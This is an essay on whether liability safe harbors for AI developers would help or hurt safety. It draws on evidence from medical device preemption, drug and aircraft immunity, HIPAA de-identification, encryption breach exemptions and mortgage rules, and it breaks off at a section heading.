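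Now the regulator adds a minimum, s. The firm concludes that no court will ask for less than s, so it considers the higher standards more likely. If its chance of being found liable after spending x was q(x), that chance is now q(x)/q(s).

In the earlier example, lax courts held a developer liable 35 percent of the time if it spent $1 million and 30 percent if it spent $2 million, and the developer chose $1 million. If a regulator requires at least $1 million, the developer's chance of liability when it spends $2 million rises to 30/35, or 86 percent. Its expected cost is then lowest at $2 million, which is the right amount. If the regulator sets the minimum at $2 million instead, the developer spends $3 million, which is too much. Kolstad and colleagues found more generally that where liability also applies, the regulator should usually set the minimum below the level of care it wants. They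 also found that a minimum makes matters worse if firms were already too careful.

This result depends on how a minimum changes what firms expect from courts. The formula implies that a developer that does exactly the minimum is certain to lose in court. This is a strong assumption, which the working paper calls the simplest one available, and it warns that the later results depend on it. If the minimum left the lax courts' behavior unchanged, the developer would stay at $1 million. If juries took compliance as evidence of care, as US law generally allows, its chance of liability might even fall. Full immunity would reduce that chance to zero, the opposite of what the model assumes. The result therefore supports a mandatory minimum combined with liability, but not a safe harbor.

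Later work has mostly strengthened the case for combining liability with safety regulation. In a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) completed its proof by adding one mild assumption. D'Antoni and Tabbach, in *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, reached a similar conclusion for harms that money only partly compensates, such as death and serious injury, when potential victims can affect their own exposure.

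### Tests that go out of date

A common objection to fixed tests for AI is that the technology changes faster than lawmakers can write rules. In the break-even example, the frontier rule needed four years to recover its $6 million cost. If new models made it obsolete after one year, each rewrite would cost $6 million and save only $1.5 million. The hospital rule would still be worth having, because it would save $12 million before it needed replacing. Obsolescence is a much better argument against detailed rules for frontier models than against rules for AI in general.

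The effect of an outdated test also depends on what it measures. Suppose a harbor protects a developer only if its model scores below a set level on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. As models improve, more of them exceed that level and their developers lose protection, so an old test errs on the side of caution. Suppose instead that the developer only has to run a list of tests and file the results. It can then keep its immunity long after the tests have stopped revealing anything about the risk. Old rules can last for years; the Texas Education Agency kept its 8.5 percent figure for special education for 13 years.

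Defenders of fixed tests reply that courts are slower still. Hand ruled on the tugs without radios four years after their barges were lost, and on the *Anna C* three years after its loss. Tugs and barges had changed little in the meantime, so other owners could still learn from the rulings. AI developers release new models every few months, so a judgment that took as long would probably concern a model that nobody uses any more. It would also settle only whether one developer had been careless with one system.

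Courts are slow and give little guidance, which leaves developers uncertain about what the law requires. But the duty of reasonable care applies from the day of release, whether or not a court has spelled it out. A developer that knows the usual test has stopped working must do something better or risk a finding of negligence. Under a safe harbor tied to that test, the developer could keep using it and stay protected, despite knowing that the test no longer works.

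A regulator can avoid this by applying a general standard before any harm occurs. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) places regulation of frontier AI on a scale from broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe, to specific rules, such as a prescribed testing protocol. For each of nine safety practices, it discusses how specific the requirement should be and who should specify it. It recommends starting with principles under close supervision and moving toward rules as understanding improves.

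Under such a system, an agency could ask a developer before release how its tests dealt with a newly discovered danger, and demand more if the answer was poor. The agency could do this without an up-to-date checklist and without waiting for an accident, but it would need staff who could tell a good answer from a bad one.

The nine practices include securing model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) and evaluating models for dangerous abilities. By Kaplow's reasoning, weight security is the better candidate for an early rule, because much of the work resembles protecting any valuable file and varies less from one model to the next. A legislature that wanted to offer immunity could start with practices like this and leave evaluations to case-by-case review until the methods settled.

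### Who finds out what went wrong

Somebody has to learn which precautions work before principles can be turned into rules, and lawsuits are one way to learn this. In US civil cases, each side can compel the other to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, a process called discovery. An injured person's lawyers might obtain the test results a developer saw before release and its engineers' messages about them. Kolstad and colleagues assume in their model that nobody knows the true size of the risk until litigation reveals it.

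Real litigation reveals less because it starts only after someone has been harmed and has identified a defendant. Many cases then end in confidential settlements, so other developers learn nothing from them. Fear of legal discovery can also make engineers reluctant to put their worries in writing.

A safe harbor can bring information out earlier if it requires disclosure. Developers might have to report failed tests and near misses to an agency, which could compare reports across companies and so gain the knowledge that the regulator has in Shavell's model. Without that requirement, immunity can keep information from coming out, because the court may dismiss the claim before discovery begins and the developer has less reason to investigate for itself.

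Suppose a developer's engineers notice an odd result that none of the required tests covers. Investigating it would cost $200,000, with a one-in-five chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cause $3 million in expected harm and would cost $500,000 to fix. On average, the investigation would prevent $500,000 in harm, net of repairs, which is more than it costs. A developer that expected to pay for the harm would investigate. A developer immune from liability would pay for the investigation and perhaps the repair, but would save nothing in damages.

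A duty to disclose known flaws does not solve this, because a developer that never looks for flaws has nothing to disclose. The safe harbor would also have to require developers to search for them, for example by logging unexplained results and letting an outside examiner investigate. If developers fear that honest records will be used against them in court, a legislature can bar that use and still let injured people prove their claims with other evidence. Developers could still be liable for the careless conduct the records describe, but some valid claims would be harder to prove.

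## What happened to safety when makers of drugs, aircraft and implants, and doctors, were shielded from lawsuits?

In theory, a developer that is immune from lawsuits stops looking for flaws once finding them no longer saves it money. US law has given similar immunity to several industries, and economists have measured what followed. None of these shields quite matches the safe harbor that legislators have in mind for AI, which would protect a firm that follows a safety process. How well each result applies to AI therefore depends partly on what the protected party had to do to qualify.

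### When federal approval blocks a lawsuit

A Medtronic balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure in 1996, and he and his wife sued. The catheter had premarket approval, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) most demanding review, which usually relies on clinical evidence. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 that this approval blocked their claims. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, approval bars claims of strict liability and of negligence in design, testing or labeling, among others, if they would impose requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones.

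Drug makers did not get the same protection. Diana Levine lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug, and she argued that its label should have warned more strongly against that method of injection. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court let her keep her jury award even though the FDA had approved the label, because the company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the agency's permission. The law firm Spilman also points out that Congress put a clause expressly overriding state requirements in the device law, but not in the rest of the drug and device statute.

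Many devices reach the market by a quicker route called clearance, which requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had refused to let clearance shield makers from lawsuits, because clearance did not impose safety requirements specific to the device. The ruling fits Geistfeld's view that a court should defer fully only to a regulator that has weighed the risks.

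Premarket approval resembles a process-based safe harbor in that an expert body reviews the product beforehand and its approval bars most claims. But makers of high-risk devices cannot sell them without approval, so the immunity removed the threat of lawsuits without leading any firm to undergo a review it would otherwise have skipped. A voluntary safe harbor for AI might lead some developers to take more care, but *Riegel* does not test that.

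*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. After *Riegel*, lawsuits over devices with premarket approval fell relative to lawsuits over cleared devices with many reported problems, so the ruling did shield manufacturers. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) found that approvals then rose more in high-risk product categories than in low-risk ones. This suggests manufacturers had been holding back risky devices, though a risky device can also be valuable.

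Galasso and Luo also found that while a mass lawsuit was under way, which took about seven years on average, the defendant was about 40 percent less likely to apply to the FDA with a new product in the same category. Rivals selling the same kind of device cut back about half as much. Applications began to recover around the second year after the case ended, and they did not fall in other product categories. Case-by-case review can therefore delay the improvements it is meant to encourage. One likely reason is that a redesign can be used as evidence that the original was defective, so lawyers advise caution about making one before the case is over.

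The devices that firms introduced during and after litigation nevertheless appear to have been safer. Injuries and deaths made up a smaller share of the problems later reported with them, and the firms' patents also suggest an improvement in safety. Galasso and Luo had no data on how often doctors used each device, so they could not calculate the risk per patient.

The study also shows how much lawsuits depend on public information. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let makers of about 100 types of device report many problems in summaries that it did not publish, and it received 5.8 million reports this way. Public reports made litigation more likely, but the unpublished ones did not. An AI developer whose incidents are not made public may therefore already have a good deal of protection from lawsuits, with or without a statutory safe harbor.

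### Michigan's immunity for drug makers

A 1995 Michigan law gave drug companies the protection from lawsuits that the Supreme Court later refused them nationally in *Wyeth*. Secrest Wardle's *Michigan Drug Immunity Repeal Gives Shot in the Arm to Plaintiffs’ Bar* (2023) lists the law's four conditions for full immunity: the FDA had approved the drug, the company had not obtained the approval by fraud, the drug and its label matched what the agency approved, and the approval was still in force.

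The exception for fraud was narrow. Jones Day's *Michigan Senate Votes to Repeal Pharmaceutical Immunity From Product Liability Suits* (2023) explains that the immunity held unless the FDA itself determined that fraud or bribery had influenced the approval. An injured patient with evidence of fraud would therefore have needed the agency to make that finding first. Some residents tried suing in other states, but those attempts failed, according to the Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate*, an analysis prepared for the state senate.

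In December 2023, Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed the repeal of Michigan's immunity for drug makers. The legislature's analysis of the enacted bill (2024) records testimony that the immunity had kept residents and attorneys general out of many national drug cases. It also records the complaint that the law relied too much on FDA approval. Drug makers still have a rebuttable presumption that they are not liable, and some damages are still capped, according to JD Supra's *Michigan Repeals Pharma Immunity*.

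The law's clearest effect was that Michigan patients lost cases they could have brought in other states. Its effect on drug safety would be very hard to detect, because companies sell the same drug with the same label across the country and Michigan has only about 3 percent of the US population. A careless company could still be sued by nearly all its customers. The same would be true if a single state gave AI developers immunity, unless its law also bound courts in other states.

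### Devices that lost a compliance defense

The closest real test of a process-based safe harbor comes from firms that lost the protection. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class II devices generally need clearance, while makers of Class I devices mostly just register their facilities. The agency sometimes moves a whole type of device, such as ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I. Rogers (2025) argues in *Regulating the Innovators* that this move both freed makers from FDA review and stopped them from citing that review to defend themselves in court.

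Rogers compared the affected device types with similar ones that the FDA had not moved. Annual hospitalizations linked to the affected types fell by 61 to 71 percent relative to what the comparison predicted. Deaths seem to have fallen too, but that estimate is uncertain because they started at only 0.2 a year for each type. New patents became roughly twice as likely to emphasize safety.

Rogers offers three pieces of evidence that liability explains the surprising fall in injuries after deregulation. First, safety improved mainly at large firms, which have assets to lose, as Shavell's account of judgment-proof firms predicts. Second, safety did not change detectably when the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, whose makers had no compliance defense to lose. Third, moving devices from Class III to Class II, which lightened the review but left the defense in place, brought no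 consistent improvement and may have increased hospitalizations.

The FDA picked device types with good safety records, so riskier ones might have fared worse. Most of the figures count injuries without adjusting for use, although the pattern held for the 15 device types where Rogers could adjust. It is unclear how much the defense protected manufacturers. Rogers describes clearance as giving substantial protection in the 1990s, but *Lohr* weakened that protection in 1996.

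The quality of the review also matters. The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, had judged clearance insufficient to assure safety. If Rogers is right about the cause, these makers were like the developer that earns immunity with paperwork, and they took more care when the paperwork stopped protecting them. A safe harbor with a demanding test might not have reduced care in the same way.

The age of the technology also mattered. Rogers estimated how the share of reports involving serious harm changed after a device type moved to Class I. On the fitted line, that share fell only for device types more than about 63 years old. Rogers's explanation is that review before sale is more valuable while people are still discovering how a product fails. Frontier AI models are at that stage, so the study gives little support for relying on lawsuits alone to control them.

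### Doctors whose patients could not sue

For many years, active-duty US service members could not sue over careless treatment in military hospitals. Their family members could sue over treatment in the same hospitals, and both groups could sue civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences to measure how immunity affects doctors. They also used closures of base hospitals, which moved patients into civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health.

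Frakes and Gruber found what they call suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital inpatients by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to the patients' health. In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, they attributed much of the reduction to fewer diagnostic tests.

Like the developer facing demanding courts, these doctors cut back when they were immune. But their immunity had no conditions, so the study cannot show what doctors would do to earn protection. Doctors also see their patients, and have professional and personal reasons, apart from damages, to avoid harming them. An AI developer may never learn who was hurt by its model, so immunity could reduce safety more in AI than it did in military hospitals.

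A safe harbor for doctors who follow clinical guidelines would be much closer to the proposals for AI. *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (Kachalia and colleagues, 2014) reviewed closed malpractice claims to estimate the effect of such a rule in Oregon. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor*, the claims dated from 2002 to 2009, and the rule would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favor in only 1 percent of them.

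Such a rule changes the result of a claim only if a guideline covers the situation, the doctor followed it, and the doctor still lost or settled. Few claims meet all three conditions. Kachalia and colleagues concluded that the larger benefit might be to patients, if the promise of protection led more doctors to follow guidelines. They could not test this with their method, because the doctors in the old claims had no safe harbor when they treated their patients. The protection would have helped doctors so rarely that it might not have persuaded many to change their habits.

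### Aircraft more than 18 years old

By the early 1990s, lawsuits had helped drive the main US makers of small aircraft out of the business. Cessna and Beech had stopped making small planes, and Piper had gone bankrupt. Thousands of planes from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying, and a maker could be sued over any of them. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended manufacturers' liability for aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once the aircraft were 18 years old. Makers of parts got the same protection 18 years after a part was installed.

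Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, saw that ending manufacturers' liability for planes once they turned 18 would separate manufacturers' care from customers' care, which usually change together. When a manufacturer's liability falls, it may build a worse product while its customers become more careful, and accident figures show only the net result. But a manufacturer cannot redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so any change in safety when a plane turns 18 has to come from its owners and pilots, who have just lost the right to sue.

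Aircraft accidents fell after a 1994 law shielded manufacturers from lawsuits over planes at least 18 years old. Tabarrok puts the drop at about 13.6 percent in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. The working paper, Helland and Tabarrok (2008), had estimated about 11 percent from records of 20,000 aircraft between 1982 and 2003. It reached almost the same figure by two methods, one based on planes that were already old enough in 1994 and the other on planes that turned 18 in later years. When they repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, the effect disappeared, as it should. A direct comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 gave a drop of about 15 percent, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance.

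In the working paper, Helland and Tabarrok also found that owners and pilots retired old planes sooner, cutting the share in active use by about 5 percent, and flew much less at night. Other precautions were harder to measure, because the records covered only planes that had been in accidents, and careful pilots have fewer accidents. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked at accidents that investigators had blamed entirely on the weather, in which the pilot's precautions should have made no difference. Planes in that group were 14.5 percent more likely to have been inspected within the past year, and their pilots filed flight plans and wore seat belts more often.

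It is less clear how many lives this saved. In the working paper, only minor accidents fell, and these made up 12 percent of the total. Helland and Tabarrok put little weight on that breakdown, however, and Tabarrok's later summary reports that major accidents not involving mechanical failure fell too.

The Act differs greatly from a process-based safe harbor because it protected a manufacturer once a plane turned 18, whether the plane was built well or badly. The study also could not show whether manufacturers would take less care in designing new planes, because a plane built after the Act would turn 18 in 2012 at the earliest, long after the data ended. Helland and Tabarrok also warn against generalizing, because aviation is heavily regulated and pilots have plenty of safety information. Many AI deployers don't have that much information about the models they use.

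### Suppliers of implant materials

Vitek made the leading jaw implant of the 1980s, and each one contained about five cents' worth of a polymer from the chemical company DuPont. The implants began to break up inside patients, and after Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) reports that DuPont, which had earned a few thousand dollars from the material, faced 651 lawsuits. It won every one that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

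DuPont and several other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers said they were unwilling to serve implant makers. The lawsuits concerned jaw and breast implants, but makers of heart valves and pacemakers needed the same materials.

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with patents for other medical devices. In the 2019 draft of their study, they estimate that implant patents fell 36 percent after 1990. US firms cut back more than foreign firms, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This supports the view that the shortage of materials caused the fall. The suppliers' own research did not decline, since implants were a small part of their business.

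Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. It protects a supplier that took no part in designing, testing or producing the implant, as long as its material met the agreed specifications and was not defective. A supplier can ask the court to dismiss the case early, which matters because a company can lose money even if it wins at trial, as one did when it lost $40 million. In the Act's first 18 years, suppliers invoked it in five cases and won all of them.

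Implant patents returned to their old level relative to other devices within four or five years. Galasso and Luo treat this as only suggestive evidence, because implant makers were also finding new suppliers and offering them better contracts. The patents did not later rise above the old trend, so the missing inventions were probably lost rather than postponed. By a rough estimate, the loss was worth at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the benefit of any injuries avoided because fewer new implants reached patients.

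This Act sets real conditions on the supplier's role and the quality of its material, but it doesn't require a safety process. It also left the implant maker, which knew most about the product, fully liable. Galasso and Luo suggest that AI could see similar withdrawals, since large AI suppliers also serve many small firms that could go bankrupt. The comparison is weaker where the supplier knows the risks better than its customers do, as a developer of frontier models often does.

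### Three effects that are easy to confuse

Both supporters and opponents of immunity for AI can cite evidence from this record, partly because the studies measure different things. Protection from lawsuits can change how much care the protected party takes, how much care other people take, and which products firms develop.

| Shield | What earned it | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance of devices | Passing a compulsory, fairly light review | Care by the protected party |
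| Immunity in military hospitals | Nothing | Care by the protected party |
| Immunity for older aircraft | The plane's age | Care by others |
| Immunity for implant materials | Staying out of the implant's design and supplying sound material | Innovation by others |
| Proposed Oregon safe harbor | Following clinical guidelines | Outcomes of past claims, not behavior |

In the two studies of the protected party's own care, device makers took more care after losing their protection, while doctors with immunity took less care without measurable harm. The theory allows for both results despite their apparent disagreement, since the doctors may have been taking too much care and the device makers too little. For AI, it therefore matters whether developers now take too much care or too little, which neither study can establish.

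When manufacturers are shielded from lawsuits, other people may take more care, but only those who can reduce the risk. Gentry and McMichael found that doctors changed how they used medical devices after *Riegel*, which they interpreted as a sign that liability had shifted from manufacturers to doctors. A patient with a defective implant can't reduce the risk, and neither can a bystander harmed by someone else's use of an AI model.

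Innovation also affects safety, sometimes indirectly. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, calculated that aircraft makers' liability costs rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986 and cut sales of new planes by 90 percent. Owners kept flying old planes, and the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Immunity could make people safer in such a market if it let more people buy better new planes. For AI, that argument depends on new models being safer than the ones they replace, which is harder to assume when each new model can also do more.

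## Did safe harbors in privacy and data security produce real protection?

US health privacy law lets organizations choose between following a checklist and having someone judge their particular facts, a choice that the shields for drugs, devices and aircraft did not give firms. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) restricts how hospitals, insurers and their contractors share patient records, but the restrictions do not apply to records that no longer identify anyone. An organization can establish that its records qualify by removing a fixed list of details or by having an expert assess the dataset.

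### Two routes to anonymous health records

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces HIPAA's privacy rule, and its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* explains both routes to de-identification. Under the Safe Harbor method, a hospital must remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, phone numbers, dates more exact than a year and most geographic detail below the level of a state. The last kind covers any other unique number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify a patient.

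Under the other method, expert determination, someone with statistical expertise has to conclude that the recipient is very unlikely to identify a patient, even by combining the data with other available information. HHS sets no numerical limit on this risk and requires no particular qualification, but it can ask to see the expert's written analysis. This resembles case-by-case review because someone weighs all the facts about one dataset, but the hospital chooses the expert, and the expert judges the risk before release rather than after harm.

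The two methods can lead to different decisions about the same data. *Testimony and Statement for the Record* (Garfinkel, 2016) describes research showing that five to seven of a patient's laboratory results can be used as a search key to find that patient's other records. An expert would have to consider whether the recipient could get the same results with a name attached, while a hospital using the list can normally leave the results in the data.

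The "actual knowledge" condition does little to close this gap. According to HHS, a hospital that knows a record lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university must remove that detail, but a hospital does not lose its protection by having read studies on how to re-identify such data. A hospital is therefore legally safest if it does not try to re-identify its own data, just as an immune developer is safest if it never investigates an odd test result.

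Most organizations use the list, which Krzyzanowski and Manson (2022) call the de facto standard in *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor*. They explain that expert determination is less common because its requirements are vague and the expert is under great pressure. But researchers who rely on the list cannot publish disease maps detailed enough to guide local health work, even though an expert might find some of those maps safe. The list can therefore be too strict for some datasets and too lenient for others.

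The geographic limits in the HIPAA safe harbor date from a 1997 attack. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist then at MIT, bought a voter list for $20 and found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts by matching the list to supposedly anonymous hospital data on birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code. HHS first proposed banning all geographic detail below the state. After researchers objected, it allowed the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people lived in the area those digits covered.

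### How well the list has held up

In 2010 HHS had researchers try to identify patients in data stripped of the listed identifiers. Kwok and Lafky, who reported the test, started with 15,000 hospital records of Hispanic patients and a marketing database of 30,000 people. As Garfinkel recounts, matching the two on sex, age and three-digit ZIP code produced 20 unique matches, but only two, or 0.013 percent of the records, were correct. The database probably covered only about 5,000 of the patients, so the rate among patients the attack could have found was nearer 0.04 percent, which is still very low.

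Data that do not meet the list have been re-identified much more often. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, examined 14 attacks, which identified 26 percent of the records on average. Twelve of them targeted data that fell short of accepted standards, and Kwok and Lafky's was the only attack on health records that met a standard. The average comes mostly from small studies, and a few unpublished studies could change it, but the gap is still good evidence for the list.

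In *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues (2017) got a very different result by using details that the list does not mention. They took data from a study of pollutants in 50 California homes and redacted them as HIPAA would require for medical records. One team then tried to name the residents, and another, which knew the answers, scored the attempts. The first team matched features such as the number of bedrooms to property records, then used a data broker's website to find who had lived at each address.

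The attackers correctly named 8 of 32 participants in one community. They found no reliable matches in the other two, where the property data were poorer and the residents more alike. The successful attack used exact birth years, which HIPAA allows. When birth years were grouped into ranges of 10 or 20 years, the attackers correctly named only one participant. This small change, suited to that dataset, would have removed most of the risk, but HIPAA's list did not require it.

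Medical records seldom give the number of bedrooms, and the attackers knew which communities the data came from. But hospital records contain other clues. *Risks to Patient Privacy* tried to match statewide hospital data from Maine and Vermont, redacted to the Safe Harbor standard, to news stories. The matching succeeded in 3.2 percent of cases in Maine and 10.6 percent in Vermont. Most patients never appear in the news, so these rates do not apply to everyone in the data.

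Language models can use clues that a person might miss. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used standard software to strip the identifiers from 222,949 clinical notes from a New York hospital, then trained a model to guess facts such as the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the model scored 78 at predicting the borough from the stripped notes, only slightly below its score of 83 from the originals.

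The attack then used these guesses to narrow down a list of patients and picked one at random. At best, it had a 0.34 percent chance of naming the right person, about 37 times the chance from guessing the most common values. That result is for an attacker with the hospital's complete patient database, which few would have. But the model had only 110 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so a stronger one might do better.

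Deven McGraw, an HHS official, answered such criticism by saying that the standard was never meant to bring the risk to zero, according to Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats a single successful attack as proof of failure, but it doesn't address the risk growing over time while the list stays the same. Some experts handle this by certifying a dataset only for a limited period, then reassessing any new releases.

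This evidence does not show that expert determination protects patients better. El Emam and colleagues reviewed one other attack on data that met a standard, a British census sample whose risks statisticians had assessed in detail. The attackers confirmed eight matches, but El Emam and colleagues could not tell what share of the records these made up. A fair test would have attackers try to identify people in the same records, prepared once under the safe harbor and once by expert determination.

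### Encryption as an excuse from reporting

State breach laws generally require a firm to tell people when it loses their personal data. Many of these laws exempt a firm that had encrypted the data, which means scrambling it so that only someone with a key or password can read it. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, studied how this exemption affected 4,325 US hospitals from 2005 to 2008.

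The exemption did lead more hospitals to install encryption. In states that exempted all encrypted data, the share of hospitals using encryption averaged 38 percent before the breach law and 52 percent afterwards. In states with a narrower exemption or none, the share went from 50 to 54 percent. Where the breach law did not apply to hospitals, the exemption brought no extra increase, which suggests that the exemption itself caused the extra increase where the law did apply.

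Publicized data losses did not fall, however. In an average year, 1.9 percent of hospitals had a publicized loss. Hospitals with encryption were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to have one than similar hospitals without it. Hospitals at greater risk might have been more likely to encrypt, so Miller and Tucker used differences between state laws to isolate the adoption that the exemption had caused. With this method, the estimated increase was 1.5 percentage points. That is almost as large as the average risk, so the exact figure is doubtful, but neither method gives any sign that encryption reduced publicized losses.

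The increase came mainly from lost equipment and fraud by insiders. Miller and Tucker suggest that staff took less care of laptops they believed to be secure, and that hospitals were less careful about which employees could open the files. Encryption does not stop an employee who has the password, or a thief who finds it with the computer. In 2006 a thief took a laptop with details of 28,400 patients from a Michigan nurse's car, and the nurse had kept the username and password with it.

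They also suggest, more importantly for safe harbors in general, that hospitals that encrypted because of the legal reward may have done it less thoroughly than those that did it to protect patients. The survey behind the study asked only whether a hospital used encryption, so a hospital that encrypted a few files counted the same as one that encrypted everything.

The study also counted incidents that reached the news or public records, not harm to patients. Losing a properly encrypted laptop may hurt nobody, so patients could have been better off even as publicized losses rose. Volunteers collected the reports and missed some incidents. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the exemption led hospitals to buy software than that it made patients less safe.

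Some states, including New York and Massachusetts, withdrew the exemption if the key was compromised too. This gives firms a reason to protect the key as well as install the software. It also makes the exemption less valuable, which may be one reason adoption rose less in the states without a blanket exemption. Exempting firms from notification also has a drawback that giving them a defense in court does not, because people who never hear about a breach cannot sue over it.

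### Defenses for firms with a cybersecurity program

Newer state laws reward firms for a whole security program instead of a single tool. Ohio's governor signed the first well-known law of this kind in August 2018. According to Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*, it gives firms an affirmative defense against tort claims, such as negligence, after a data breach. To qualify under the Ohio Revised Code's *Chapter 1354*, a firm can create, maintain and comply with a written program that "reasonably conforms" to a recognized cybersecurity framework.

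Those two words bring back some of the uncertainty that a safe harbor is supposed to remove. Nobody certifies the program in advance, as the operator of a privacy seal would, so the firm learns whether it qualified only when a court examines its program after a breach. But the same wording makes the defense harder to earn with paperwork, because a firm that wrote a good program and ignored it has not complied with it. Ohio also requires firms to update their programs within a year when the framework they follow changes, and HIPAA's list has no such requirement.

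Some firms can qualify for Ohio's safe harbor largely by obeying laws that already bind them. *Ohio's new data protection act* (2019), a summary from the Goering Center, a business center at the University of Cincinnati, lists HIPAA among the qualifying laws. A hospital that already follows HIPAA's security requirements would therefore gain a defense without doing anything new. The act does give a shop with no such duties a reason to start a security program.

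The reward is limited, though. According to KMK Law's *Ohio’s Data Protection Act*, the defense does not apply to claims for breach of contract, claims under other statutes or enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission. For a firm that expects few negligence suits, like the developer facing lax courts, the defense may not be worth its cost.

Other states have varied the design. Utah created a similar defense in 2021, but a firm loses the defense if it knew about the threat that led to the breach and did not act within a reasonable time. Connecticut's law, passed the same year, protects compliant firms only from punitive damages, which a court adds to punish a defendant. Texas adopted a comparable limit in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees, with lighter requirements for the smallest ones.

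It is unclear whether any of these laws has reduced breaches or led more firms to adopt a security program, or how well the defenses hold up in court. Measuring the effect on breaches would take a comparison like Miller and Tucker's, between similar firms in states with and without such a law. Firms that settle early never test the defense in court. Legislators who copy these laws for AI are adopting a popular design without good evidence that it improves security.

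### Firms that would otherwise do nothing

Hospitals removed the listed identifiers and installed encryption software, which the HIPAA list and the encryption exemption rewarded. As Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts, they had less reason to check for revealing combinations of details or to control who held the passwords. They may also neglect the methods Garfinkel gives as an example, swapping details between similar records or adding small random changes. These can sometimes protect patients better and leave researchers with more accurate statistics, but using them does not excuse a hospital from removing anything on the list.

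Defenders of simple lists reply that, without a list, many organizations would not use a careful expert. El Emam and colleagues argue that without an accepted method, some organizations would stop sharing data, while others would release data that identify people more easily. The strength of this argument depends on what each organization would have done without a list.

Suppose all hospitals are the same size, and careless hospitals expose 1 percent of their patients, hospitals that follow the list expose 0.1 percent, and hospitals that hire an expert expose 0.01 percent. If every hospital switches to the list, exposure falls by 0.9 percentage points at each hospital that was careless and rises by 0.09 points at each hospital that had hired an expert. The list reduces the total number of patients exposed as long as more than one hospital in eleven would otherwise have been careless.

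The reply is therefore strong where many organizations take little care and a short list covers most of the danger, as may be the case for small businesses that deploy an AI chatbot. The reply is weaker for a frontier developer that already tests its models well beyond any list. Such a developer might cut back that testing, and the largest dangers may be ones that no list yet covers.

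## How did lenders and executives respond to safe harbors in financial regulation?

Behavior near the edge of a safe harbor is easier to observe in finance than in data security. US lenders report most of their mortgages to the government, and executives have to report each sale of their own company's shares. Economists can therefore see how many loans or trades fall on either side of a legal line, and how they turned out.

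### Three levels of protection for a mortgage

After the housing crash, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which requires mortgage lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith judgment that each borrower can repay. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) wrote the rule that implements this requirement, which took effect on January 10, 2014. A lender must check eight factors, including income, other debts and credit history. A borrower who thinks the lender judged carelessly can sue within three years, or use the claim to fight foreclosure at any later time. The CFPB expected damages to average almost $30,000 in suits brought within three years and more than $50,000 in later foreclosure cases, plus legal costs.

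Lenders can avoid most of this risk by making a "qualified mortgage". Such a loan cannot run for more than 30 years or allow interest-only payments, and its fees are generally limited to 3 percent of the loan. Under the original rule, the borrower's monthly payments on the mortgage and all other debts also could not exceed 43 percent of gross monthly income, or $4,300 for someone earning $10,000 a month.

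The loan's price then determines how strong the protection is. The rule compares the loan's annual percentage rate with the average rate offered to low-risk borrowers.

| Type of loan | Lender's protection | What the borrower can argue |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, less than 1.5 percentage points above the benchmark | Conclusive safe harbor | Only that the loan did not really qualify |
| Qualified, but more expensive | Rebuttable presumption | That, for example, the payments left too little to live on |
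| Not qualified | None; case-by-case review | That the lender's judgment was unreasonable |

The CFPB temporarily exempted loans from the 43 percent limit if Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy most ordinary mortgages, were willing to buy them. The limit therefore applied mainly to "jumbo" loans, which are too large for those companies to buy and made up about 5 percent of the market in 2014.

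### What happened at 43 percent

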